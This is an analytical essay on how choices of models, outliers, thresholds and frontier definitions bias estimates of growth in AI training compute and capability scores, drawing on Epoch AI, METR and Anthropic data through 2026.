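They offered two explanations. Either a single trend slowed after 2017, or a separate group of very large models split off in late 2015 and OpenAI mixed the two groups. They preferred the second explanation because ordinary models had grown at about the same rate before and after 2017, and the very large models reflected a sharp change in funding, with rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. A single trend also did not fit what Lyzhov had found after 2017.

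Neither explanation fully accounts for the table, where growth in every column is slower over the whole period than in either part. A change in growth rate alone cannot produce this, because the slope of a continuous trend is a weighted average of its growth rates and must fall between the slowest and the fastest. There must also be a drop in level between the two parts. The line for all models ends the first period at about 10²¹ FLOP and starts the second at about 5 × 10¹⁹, or 20 times lower.

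The drop may come partly from sampling. The second period is shorter but has twice as many models, and less-cited papers are easier to find when they are recent. The drop may also be due to chance. The 95% interval is 2.8 to 6.2 months for OpenAI's window and 3.3 to 7.1 months for all models in the later period. Both include 5.7 months, so the data are compatible with steady growth that looks steeper in one stretch because it happened to end with some unusually large runs.

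The separate trend for very large models has also not held up well. Sevilla and colleagues picked out these models by eye, then set a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. However, two lower thresholds gave similar doubling times, of 10.7 and 11.6 months. A 10.7-month doubling time means growth of about 2.2x a year, far below the 5x that Epoch AI now estimates for frontier language models since 2020. The single line through the whole period implies 4.3x a year, much closer to Epoch AI's estimate.

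In a summary of their paper, Sevilla and colleagues wrote that analyses based on OpenAI's figure had been biased towards fast progress by about a factor of two. That factor applies to the doubling time; the difference in yearly growth is nearly 12x against about 4x, and it compounds. OpenAI's figure was close to the larger dataset's estimate for the same years, so most of the error came from applying it to later years.

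The end date continued to matter as the dataset grew. Epoch AI found in 2024 that ending the fit in June 2020 instead of May 2024 lowered the estimated growth rate for notable models from 4.1x to 3.2x a year, but raised the rate for frontier models from 5.3x to 6.9x.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Much of the disagreement comes from two Go-playing systems that DeepMind trained in 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The estimates researchers used at the time put both far above the trend. High points make a fitted line steeper when they come near the end of the window, as these did in OpenAI's, and flatter when they come early, as these do in a window from 2016 to 2022.

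The same outliers can make growth seem to speed up in one fit window and slow down in a later one. Suppose true growth is 4.0x a year, each six-year window contains 30 evenly spaced models, and two models from October 2017 are 1.5 orders of magnitude above the trend. The fitted rate is 4.9x a year for 2012 to the end of 2017, but 3.6x for 2016 to the end of 2021.

Outliers have more effect on a trend fitted to fewer models. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to record-setting models, meaning those that used more compute than any earlier model. For 2016 to 2022, their text gives a doubling time of about one year with the two AlphaGo systems and 7.5 months without them. Their table gives 8.5 months with the two systems, so the difference may be much smaller than the text suggests. Including them also shortened the list from nine record-setters to seven, because several later models no longer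 beat the record.

In Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, the AlphaGo systems had almost no effect on frontier growth over the whole period from 2010, which was 5.26x a year with them and 5.30x without, because they were too close to the middle of the period to tilt the line. But when Epoch AI allowed the growth rate to change once, the change came in about 2018, and growth after it was 3.3x a year with the systems and 4.2x without. The two segments of the line had to meet, and the AlphaGo systems were right beside the join. They raised the join, so the second segment started too high and had to rise more slowly to reach the later models.

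Letting the line jump at the break removes this constraint. Growth after the jump was 4.35x a year with the AlphaGo systems and 4.82x without them. With the systems included, the line with a jump also scored better on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, than the line that gave 3.3x. The best-scoring lines give similar growth rates, 4.35x a year with the systems and 4.2x without them.

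Epoch AI excluded two game-playing models from its main estimate of recent frontier growth because they were not typical of modern machine learning. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data, and the two entries were enough to distort the trend. Excluding them is reasonable if the goal is to measure how much developers are scaling up mainstream models. Sevilla and colleagues similarly warned that record-setting models reflect expensive efforts to advance the state of the art more than the general trend.

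The argument for keeping these outliers is that they were real training runs. If the target is the largest run at each date, the trend should describe them, and removing them narrows the target. It is also risky to decide what counts as an outlier after seeing its effect on the slope. A rule set in advance would be easier to defend, but excluding all game-playing systems, for example, would also remove AlphaStar. Sevilla and colleagues did apply a general rule to low outliers, dropping models more than two standard deviations below others of about the same date. They kept high outliers by default because they were interested in models that pushed the limits.

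For these data, it is probably best to report both results and allow for a jump, because the conclusion then barely depends on the two systems.

Epoch AI has since changed the figures, and its table now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. Lyzhov had put AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³, roughly 300 times higher. Neither system is a high outlier at the new values. Epoch AI's changelog, which runs to July 2025, does not mention the revision. Leaving out the simulated games would produce a much lower figure, but it is unclear whether Epoch AI did this.

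With the new figures, both the fast growth that OpenAI reported and the stall that Lyzhov found would largely disappear. The largest run in the table before 2018 becomes Google's translation system GNMT, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. From AlexNet to the end of 2017, the record rises about 14,000-fold instead of 300,000-fold, doubling every 4.6 months. From then to GPT-3, it rises 47-fold instead of 1.5-fold, doubling about every five months. But if the lower figures leave out the simulated games, they understate the compute DeepMind used, and an analyst tracking the scale of the largest projects would need to add it back.

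## Trends fitted only to frontier models

Analysts who want to know how fast the largest training runs are growing usually fit a trend only to the leading models. They use various rules to decide which models count as leading, and the choice of rule can change the estimated growth rate for the same field.

### Four ways to define the frontier

In the table, y is the base-10 logarithm of a model's training compute.

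| Rule | A model qualifies if | Target quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | its y exceeds that of every earlier model | The largest run to date |
| Top-N at release | fewer than N earlier models have a larger y | The leading group of runs |
| Top quantile | its y is in the top share (such as 10%) of models released that year | The upper end of the whole field |
| Distance above the trend | its y is at least z standard deviations above the average for models released around the same time | Projects that are unusually large for their date |

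Setting N to one gives the record-setter rule. Andrew Lohn used a variant in 2023 that, according to Epoch AI, kept models within 10% of the previous record holder's compute.

The rules select very different groups of models. The lists below show the result of applying each rule to the 64 entries from 2023 in Epoch AI's table of notable models with compute figures. The distance rule compares each model only with others from 2023. The last row uses the fixed minimum for Epoch AI's current "large-scale" category.

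| Rule | Models kept | Smallest model kept (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters | 3 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Top 10% | 6 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Top ten at release | 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| At least 0.76 standard deviations above average | 12 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| More than 10²³ FLOP | 28 | 1.6 × 10²³ |

The three record-setters are GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. GPT-4 Turbo's figure is only about 5% higher than GPT-4's, far less than the uncertainty in either estimate, so a small revision could remove it from the list.

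Selecting the top N models requires complete data only near the top, whereas selecting a top quantile requires a reliable count of all models. Epoch AI warns that the number of published models above 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times higher than its projections, which cover only notable models. If a list omits three-quarters of all models, and all the missing ones are small, the top 10% of the list is the top 2.5% of all models.

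A top-N ranking that starts with an empty list includes the first N models regardless of their size. For example, the tenth entry in Epoch AI's table, which begins in 2010, is a traffic-sign classifier that used 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about 1/55 as much as the largest entry up to that point. The classifier would count as a frontier model in a top-10 ranking that started with this table, and small early entries like it would make growth look too fast. Including models from earlier decades largely avoids this problem.

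Near-duplicates can also take up places in a top-N list. The table lists Google's PaLM and two later versions of it, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. With all three in the ranking, Meta's LLaMA-65B narrowly misses the top ten at its release in February 2023, but it would be included if PaLM were counted only once.

### Why more models mean a higher maximum

The largest value in a group tends to be higher when the group is bigger. Suppose the log compute of each year's models follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The expected value of the largest of n models is then m + s × e(n), where

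e(n) = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The expression n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the maximum, because any of the n models can be at x and the other n − 1 must be below it.

Suppose the logarithm of training compute is normally distributed across models, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude (OOM). The largest of ten training runs is then expected to be 1.54 OOM above the mean, and the largest of 100 is expected to be 2.51 OOM above it. If the number of models grows from ten to 100 a year over five years, the expected maximum rises by 0.97 OOM, or about 0.19 OOM a year. The largest run therefore grows about 1.6x a year even though the distribution hasn't changed. If the average also grew 4x a year, the largest run would grow about 6.2x a year.

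The size of this effect depends on the selection rule. The table applies three rules to one year's models at a time.

| Models kept each year | Average height above the mean with 10 models (OOM) | With 100 models (OOM) | Added growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 1.54 | 2.51 | 1.6x a year |
| The five largest | 0.74 | 2.02 | 1.8x a year |
| The largest 10% | 1.54 | 1.73 | 1.1x a year |

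Keeping the five largest models each year adds more growth to the trend than keeping only the largest, because five models are half the field in the first year and only 5% of it in the last. The top-10% rule and a cut-off at a fixed number of standard deviations largely avoid this problem because both keep a roughly constant share of the field.

A record can also rise when the distribution of models and the number released each year stay the same. With ten models a year, the expected record is 1.54 orders of magnitude above the mean after one year and 2.51 after ten, because it is then the highest of 100 models instead of 10. A list of record-setting models can never show a decline, and a stall leaves a gap in the list instead of a run of low points.

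Whether a trend should include growth that comes from a larger number of models depends on what the trend is meant to measure. If 100 teams now train models where ten did before, the largest run is bigger, and a trend in the largest run should include that increase. But the same slope would be misleading as a measure of how quickly a typical developer is scaling up. It would also be a poor basis for extrapolation, because going from 100 models a year to 1,000 adds only another 0.73 orders of magnitude.

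The increase is an artefact if the field produced 100 models every year and dataset compilers at first found a random ten of them. In practice, compilers tend to find the largest models first, so the artefact is probably smaller than calculated.

Treating models as random draws is also a simplification, because companies choose the size of their largest runs to suit their budgets and chips. The frontier depends most on how many developers can afford a run near the record, so 90 extra university models would probably not move it.

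Even so, the growing number of models could explain much of the gap between the frontier and notable-model trends. In the 2024 analysis, the frontier trend was steeper by 0.11 OOM a year. Epoch AI's table has eight models from 2012 and 64 from 2023. With a standard deviation of 1 OOM, that increase would raise the expected maximum by 0.92 OOM in 11 years, or about 0.08 a year, though some of the increase in models may only reflect better coverage of recent years.

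### How a fixed floor flattens the trend

A short calculation shows how much growth a fixed floor hides. If log compute is normally distributed and the analyst keeps only models above a floor c, the average of those that remain is

m + s × λ(α), where α = (c − m)/s and λ(α) = φ(α)/(1 − Φ(α))

The second term is the amount by which the floor raises the average, and it shrinks as the field grows. If the true slope is b, the slope among the remaining models is

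b × [1 − λ(α)(λ(α) − α)]

The factor in square brackets is always between zero and one, so under these assumptions a fixed floor can only flatten the line.

| Position of the floor | Models above the floor | Share of the true slope that remains | Measured growth if true growth is 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 2% | 11% | 1.2x |
| 1 above | 16% | 20% | 1.3x |
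| At the mean | 50% | 36% | 1.7x |
| 1 below | 84% | 63% | 2.4x |
| 2 below | 98% | 89% | 3.4x |

Excluding models below 10²³ FLOP would make true growth of 4x look like about 1.6x, given the share of models below that floor in Epoch AI's table for 2023. The same growth would look like about 2.7x given the much smaller share for 2025. An analyst using this floor could therefore report an acceleration when the growth rate had stayed the same and only the share of models above the floor had risen.

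An inclusion threshold that rises with the frontier avoids most of this problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) includes systems that had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when they first became operational, so its dataset always covers the top two orders of magnitude of performance. It found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months.

### The "large-scale" models of 2022

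Sevilla and colleagues defined their group of very large models by how far each model was above the trend. They set the threshold at 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of systems published within two years of each model, to match the models they had chosen by eye. The table compares this threshold with the two lower ones, using the data for 2016 to 2022.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Large-scale models | Their doubling time | 95% interval | Doubling time of the rest |
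|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 7.6 to 21.9 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 7.8 to 19.5 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 8.3 to 22.1 months | 6.7 months |

The doubling time changes little across the three thresholds, but this is a weaker test than it looks because the estimates share most of their data. The 20 models above the highest threshold are also in the other two groups. At the lowest threshold, 32 of the 83 models (39%) are classed as unusually large. The paper lists 13 systems or families, including OpenAI Five, DALL-E and Megatron-LM, that could reasonably be classed either way.

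The large-scale group's slow growth is also surprising given how the rule works. If the spread of log compute is constant, compute for models a fixed number of standard deviations above the average should grow at about the same rate as in the field overall. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

The comparison window could also cause part of the flattening. A model from 2018 is compared with both earlier and later models, but one from the last months of the dataset is compared only with earlier ones, which are about a year older on average. With growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, the average for those earlier models is about 0.6 OOM too low. This makes the threshold too low for the newest models, so smaller ones are included and the line flattens.

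### The running top ten

In 2024 Epoch AI replaced the distance rule with one that selects the ten largest training runs as of each release date. It considered the new rule simpler, less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models, and closer to its staff's idea of a frontier model. For 2010 to May 2024, the old rule would have given growth of 3.7x a year (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x), while the new one gave 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x). Compounded over 14 years, the higher rate gives about 150 times as much total growth.

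The old rule's result is close to the 4.1x growth of notable models as a whole. This is expected because the rule compares each model with the average of its neighbours. The top-ten rule tracks the upper end of the distribution, which grew faster than the average over this period.

Compute growth at the frontier slowed around 2018 to 4.2x a year, excluding the AlphaGo systems, which was almost the same as the rate for notable models. Epoch AI suggested, but was not confident, that developers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments used much less compute than the available hardware allowed, and that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

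The number of models does not seem to explain the slowdown. The table has eight models from 2012, 24 from 2018 and 64 from 2023. Under the same assumptions as before, those increases would raise the expected maximum by about 0.09 OOM a year in the first period and 0.08 in the second.

Epoch AI also tested whether the choice of N = 10 mattered. It describes the test as covering N from 1 to 20, but reports results only for 5 to 20. Growth ranged from 5.15x a year for N = 11 to 5.44x for N = 17, with no clear trend as N increased. For every value of N, a line with a break fitted better than a single line in all the random resamples of the data.

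These results show that the choice between a top five and a top 20 is unimportant here. They are weaker evidence about record-setters, because they exclude the smallest values of N, where a single outlier has the most influence. In the comparison with China, switching from the top ten to the largest run alone changed the estimate for non-Chinese models more than any change of N did in the 2024 test.

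Applying the rule within a single company gives less precise estimates. Among models in their developer's top ten at release, compute grew 5.3x a year at OpenAI (2.5x to 10.2x), 4.9x at Google DeepMind (3.8x to 6.1x) and 7.1x at Meta (4.8x to 10.1x). Restricting OpenAI's list to its flagship GPT models raised the estimate to 10.9x, but with only five models the interval was 4.0x to 62.6x. Epoch AI considered the full sample more representative.

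### How language models caught up

A single line fitted to the ten largest language models at each date gives a growth rate of 10.0x, slightly above the 9.5x for notable language models. The estimate falls to 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) only if the line can bend in mid-2020. Allowing a jump as well gives 6.7x.

A simple model shows how catching up can produce a rate like 9.5x. Suppose the overall frontier grows by 0.7 OOM (5x) a year for seven years. Language models start 2 OOM behind and catch up after three years, so they grow by an extra 0.67 OOM a year until then. If models are spread evenly over the seven years, growth in the first three has a weight of 39% in the fitted slope, which is

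0.7 + 0.39 × 0.67 ≈ 0.96 OOM a year

or about 9x. No language model developer has to scale up faster than the frontier after the third year. An analyst who extended the 9x line for another five years would overestimate compute about 20-fold.

This is a selection effect because analysts choose the domain with hindsight. They study language models closely because those models became the largest in the field, while types of models that stayed small get less attention. A group that starts well below the frontier and ends at it must have grown faster than the frontier. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar difference in 2022, when they estimated that compute doubled every 4.8 months for language models and every 6.0 months for vision models. The 13 game-playing systems they studied showed no consistent trend.

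The starting date contributes too. Epoch AI started its window in June 2017 because Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, that month, and because it had only 21 earlier estimates for notable language models. This excludes GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, among other models. In Epoch AI's later table, no language model exceeds GNMT's compute until RoBERTa Large in July 2019. At least one language model had therefore reached the frontier before the window opens, and the new language models at the start of the window were much smaller.

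The order in which analysts apply their filters also affects which models stay in the data. BERT-Large, a Google language model from October 2018, used 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That ranks it fourth among language models in the table at the time, but outside the overall top ten, where the tenth-largest model had used 4.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Ranking language models separately keeps the period when they were still catching up, while ranking all models together and then selecting the language models removes most of it. Epoch AI ranked all models together before selecting the language models in its comparison with China, and says the main effect was to leave out language models from before 2020 that were still catching up.

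### Later tests and the current estimate

In a later study, Epoch AI split the growth in frontier training compute into faster chips, more chips and longer training. It found that training compute for the ten largest models at each date since 2018 grew 4.2x a year, close to its earlier estimate for the frontier after 2018. Chip performance grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and training time 1.53x.

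Multiplying the three rates gives only about 3.6x a year. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to missing data, because it knew the number of chips for some models and the training time for others. When it used only models with all three figures, the combined growth was 4.3x a year. Missing values can therefore distort a breakdown of growth even when the trend in total compute is accurate.

Changing N to 5 or 15 made no statistically significant difference to any of the trends. The largest change was in the top-five list, where extra chips accounted for 48% of the growth in compute, compared with 40% in the top ten. Starting in 2017 or 2019 instead of 2018 also gave similar results, although chip performance grew 1.6x a year with the 2017 start. The total growth rate is less sensitive to these choices than the share of growth attributed to each source.

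Epoch AI's current growth estimate for frontier language models is 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This estimate defines frontier models as the top five, but Epoch AI's documentation has also used the top ten, so readers comparing its figures need to check which definition each one uses. Epoch AI's tests suggest that the choice has little effect on the growth rate, though it changes which models are included.

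The current figure may also be somewhat out of date. Epoch AI says compute among the top five has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that increase would take 5.7 years, which suggests that the data end around late 2025. Epoch AI's largest listed run is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A ranking by compute can also miss the most capable models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, citing Epoch AI, that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. In Epoch AI's table as of September 2025, the fifth-largest model used 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the tenth-largest used 3.0 × 10²⁵. According to IT之家, some of the Claude models released in 2026 used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even models that advanced the frontier of capability may therefore have used too little compute to make a top-five or top-ten list.

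## Which AI systems are tested for capability trends

A model has a capability score only if someone has tested it, which takes staff time and, for unreleased models, the company's permission. Capability trends therefore use far fewer models than compute trends, so one or two models can noticeably change the fitted rate.

### METR's choice of models

METR tries to evaluate notable releases, but it warns readers not to treat its time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of AI systems acting autonomously. It also tests some models to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR publishes a result once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate.

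Each METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff set up access, adjust the software that gives the model its tools, run six attempts at each task (about 1,000 runs in total), and then check for cheating. METR listed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its release date, 19 November 2025, but did not list Gemini 3 Pro until 3 February 2026, 11 weeks after its release. Gemini 3 Pro had come out a day before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had the highest ECI score of any model in 2025. METR also names three recent models for which it had published no time horizon: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

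METR tests some weaker models. In August 2025 it listed gpt-oss-120b, with a horizon of 42 minutes, on the same day as GPT-5, with 137 minutes. But risk assessments mostly concern the strongest models, so a tester that prioritizes these assessments could end up skipping models it expects to fall below the trend.

For example, suppose that horizons double every 196 days, METR's figure for the period since 2019, and that individual models scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM. If a tester skips every model below the trend, the remaining models average 0.16 OOM above it. Doing this throughout the period raises the line without changing its slope. It also removes about 40% of the scatter, so over three years the share of the variation that the line explains rises from 86% to 94%, and progress looks smoother than it was. If the tester skips below-trend models only in the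 last of the three years, the slope rises too, and the estimated doubling time falls to 174 days.

A trend fitted only to record-setting models is less vulnerable to this problem, because models below the record are excluded anyway. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this as the usual approach in earlier analyses by Epoch AI and METR. Failing to test a record-setter is more serious. The table below uses time horizons from METR's original task suite, published by Epoch AI, for models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

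| Models tested | Record-setters | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All those listed | 11 | 140 days |
| All except o3 | 12 | 141 days |
| All except Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 148 days |

Without o3, two weaker models (o4-mini and Claude Opus 4) become record-setters. The doubling time barely changes, because all three models came out near the middle of the period. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.5 has a larger effect, because it is the newest model and well above the others.

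The strongest models can also be missing because the tests are too easy for them. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If analysts drop such models or cap their scores at 16 hours, the recent end of the trend line will be too low. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

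### The acceleration in the best ECI score

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by 8.3 points per year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points per year afterwards. The analysis covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record.

Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet. It tried 5,000 possible meeting dates, leaving out the first and last tenths of the period, and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The bent line scored better than a single straight one on two measures that penalise extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setters 2,000 times, the bent line scored better in 90% of the resamples on one measure and about 80% on the other.

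| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The earlier rate depends on very few models. Epoch AI normally excludes models from before 2023 from the index and requires at least four benchmark scores per model. For this analysis it included older models, some with only three scores, although every model that set a record had at least four. Four of the 17 records date from December 2021 to March 2022, and only two more, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, came in the next two years.

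The size of the acceleration therefore depends heavily on the starting model. Measured from one model to another, growth up to Claude 3 Opus was about 10 points a year from DeepMind's Gopher, 4 points from GPT-3.5, and less than 1 point from GPT-4. All three rates are below 15.5 points a year, so growth accelerated whichever of these starting models is used. Epoch AI says that leaving out models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions.

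Errors in the early scores could also exaggerate the acceleration. GPT-3.5 scores 119 points on the index, with an interval from 104 to 122, while the intervals for leading models in 2025 are usually less than 10 points wide. A model is more likely to set a record if its score is an overestimate, and large overestimates are more likely among the early models. If the first few records are too high, growth before the break looks slower than it was.

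Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve that steepens gradually, so its test is evidence that growth sped up, but not that it changed suddenly in April 2024.

### Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* includes such curves. Epoch AI studied four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI selected the data in four ways.

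| Selection | What enters the fit |
|---|---|
| Record-setters | Models that scored higher than every earlier one |
| Named releases | Main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Daily best | The highest score available on each day |
| Interpolated daily best | A daily series that rises in a straight line from each record to the next |

The last version deals with a problem in the others, where more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The named releases are also useful because a model's inclusion does not depend on its score.

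Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to each series, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well the curve predicted later scores, then added one observation and repeated. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. It also checked whether leaving out a single observation, or a block of 10% of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first.

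Growth sped up on three of the four measures under all four selections. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted those three measures best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. A single straight line predicted WeirdML best, but that series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

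All four selections draw on public models that someone had chosen to test. Their agreement shows that the rule for picking models from this pool made little difference, but a bias in the pool would affect all four.

The separate lines in *Trends in AI* rise 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. These are rates for two types of model, not two periods, and non-reasoning models kept coming out after September 2024. Once reasoning models were scoring higher, developers had less incentive to put their best work into non-reasoning ones.

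That shift alone could produce a gap. Suppose the best score overall rises by 10 points a year for three years. Halfway through, the leading developers switch to reasoning models, and the non-reasoning models that still appear improve by only 4 points a year. A line fitted to all the non-reasoning models then rises by 7 points a year, and one fitted to the reasoning models rises by 10. Reasoning models seem to improve about 1.4 times as fast, even though the best score rose at a constant rate.

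The best ECI score across all models also rose faster after 2024, so the acceleration is not just a product of this split. Epoch AI notes that developers made several related changes within a few months: models began to write out their reasoning, companies used more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and models used more computation to answer each question. Comparing the two types of model cannot show how much each change contributed to the acceleration.

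In two pairs of related models, the reasoning model scored three to five points higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 140.4, and Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model built from it four months later, scored 145.1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3, compared with 136.5 for a version of DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. Two pairs cannot show whether reasoning models also improve faster.

A jump of about this size could explain why the estimated break in the ECI comes before the first reasoning model. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, while the 90% interval for the break ends on 19 August. Epoch AI's two lines had to meet, so they could not represent a jump directly. If the later line is h points higher at the time of the jump and k points a year steeper, the two lines cross h/k years earlier. With slopes of 6 and 14 points, a jump of 3.4 points in September would put the crossing in early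 April:

3.4 / (14 − 6) ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

### Anthropic's unreleased models

METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and the gap between these and a company's best internal models may change over time. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR has also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, for a risk report covering early 2026.

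Anthropic tracks its own models with the AECI, its internal version of the ECI. It can calculate the AECI for models that outsiders have never used, but outsiders therefore cannot repeat the tests.

To look for acceleration, analysts fit one line to AECI scores before a chosen date and another to scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. According to Mowshowitz, a 2026 system card (the testing report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku put this ratio at about 1.7. The card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x.

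METR conducted its own study at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores, training compute figures and about 15 interviews with staff. It found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

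Four of the models in the study had never been released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as "Unreleased 2022" and Models 2, 3 and 4. The last three finished training between July and October 2026, so they are at the recent end of the series, where each model has the most influence on the slope.

Including internal models would not change the slope if their lead over public models and their share of the data stayed constant, but here they are concentrated in the last few months. To measure what Anthropic can build, the dataset should ideally also include its best internal models from 2023, 2024 and 2025. If those models were well ahead of the public ones, including them would raise the earlier part of the line, and the effect on the ratio would depend on when the gap was largest.

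Inconsistent dating can also distort the trend. An internal model can enter the series when its training ends, while a public model may enter on its release date, after weeks of testing. Suppose scores rise steadily by 15 points a year, and all models are public except those in the last three months of a one-year window. If the internal models are dated two months earlier than they would be under the public models' standard, their scores appear 2.5 points too high for their dates. The fitted slope becomes 17.8 points a year, or 1.19 times the true rate, even though progress has not accelerated.

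Some of the internal models were only slightly ahead of public models. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher on METR's chart than public models with the same dates. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, they lead by about three weeks. The increase from 1.7x to 1.9x therefore probably comes more from the later version of Model 3 and from Model 4.

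### One jump or a lasting acceleration

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, scored far above the company's earlier models. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out the view that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. He had always doubted this view, but writes that one could argue for it from public models alone.

A single jump can easily look like faster growth. If models are spread evenly over a year, a jump halfway through adds 1.5 times its size to the fitted slope. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, plus a single six-point jump in April 2026. A line fitted from October 2025 to October 2026 would have a slope of 24 points a year, 1.6 times the underlying rate. A nine-point jump would make it 1.9 times the underlying rate.

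Models released or trained after the jump can help distinguish the two explanations. Over the following six months, scores should rise by 7.5 points if the old rate of 15 points a year still holds, but by 14.5 points if the rate is now 29. The unreleased models are so important to METR's conclusion because they add to the few observations after Mythos.

To see how much the choice of models and trend lines mattered, dprkay redrew METR's chart with only public models, only Opus models (Anthropic's largest before Mythos), and other subsets. A jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line also fitted the data well.

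| Models and lines | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku system card, without the newest internal models | About 1.7x |
| METR's estimate, with the newest internal models | 1.9x |
| Sonnet models left out, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63x |
| Jump at Mythos, with faster growth starting ten weeks later | 1.69x |

The last two ratios come from one commenter's adjustments to a chart and have no intervals, so they are much weaker evidence than METR's estimate, though both fall within METR's interval. They suggest that a jump may account for some, but not all, of the measured acceleration. The commenter thought the rate had doubled only recently and was closer to 1.5 times the earlier rate for much of 2026.

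The same charts show signs that the other models are catching up with the Mythos models. Without the Mythos models, recent scores rise by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 points for the Mythos models. These rates cannot both last long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be training its other models on outputs from Mythos, which would raise their scores quickly until they had closed most of the gap. Extending their recent trend would then overestimate later growth, as it did for language models that were catching up in compute.

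### Easily graded tasks and a slow baseline

METR gave reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be too low or too high. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of METR's summary, the acceleration could be larger because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI scores had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. It could be smaller because the AECI concentrates on tasks with easily checked answers, or because Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, had been unusually slow.

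The first reason for a smaller figure also applies to Epoch AI's results. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can often check answers. This makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies have tried to improve at them. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

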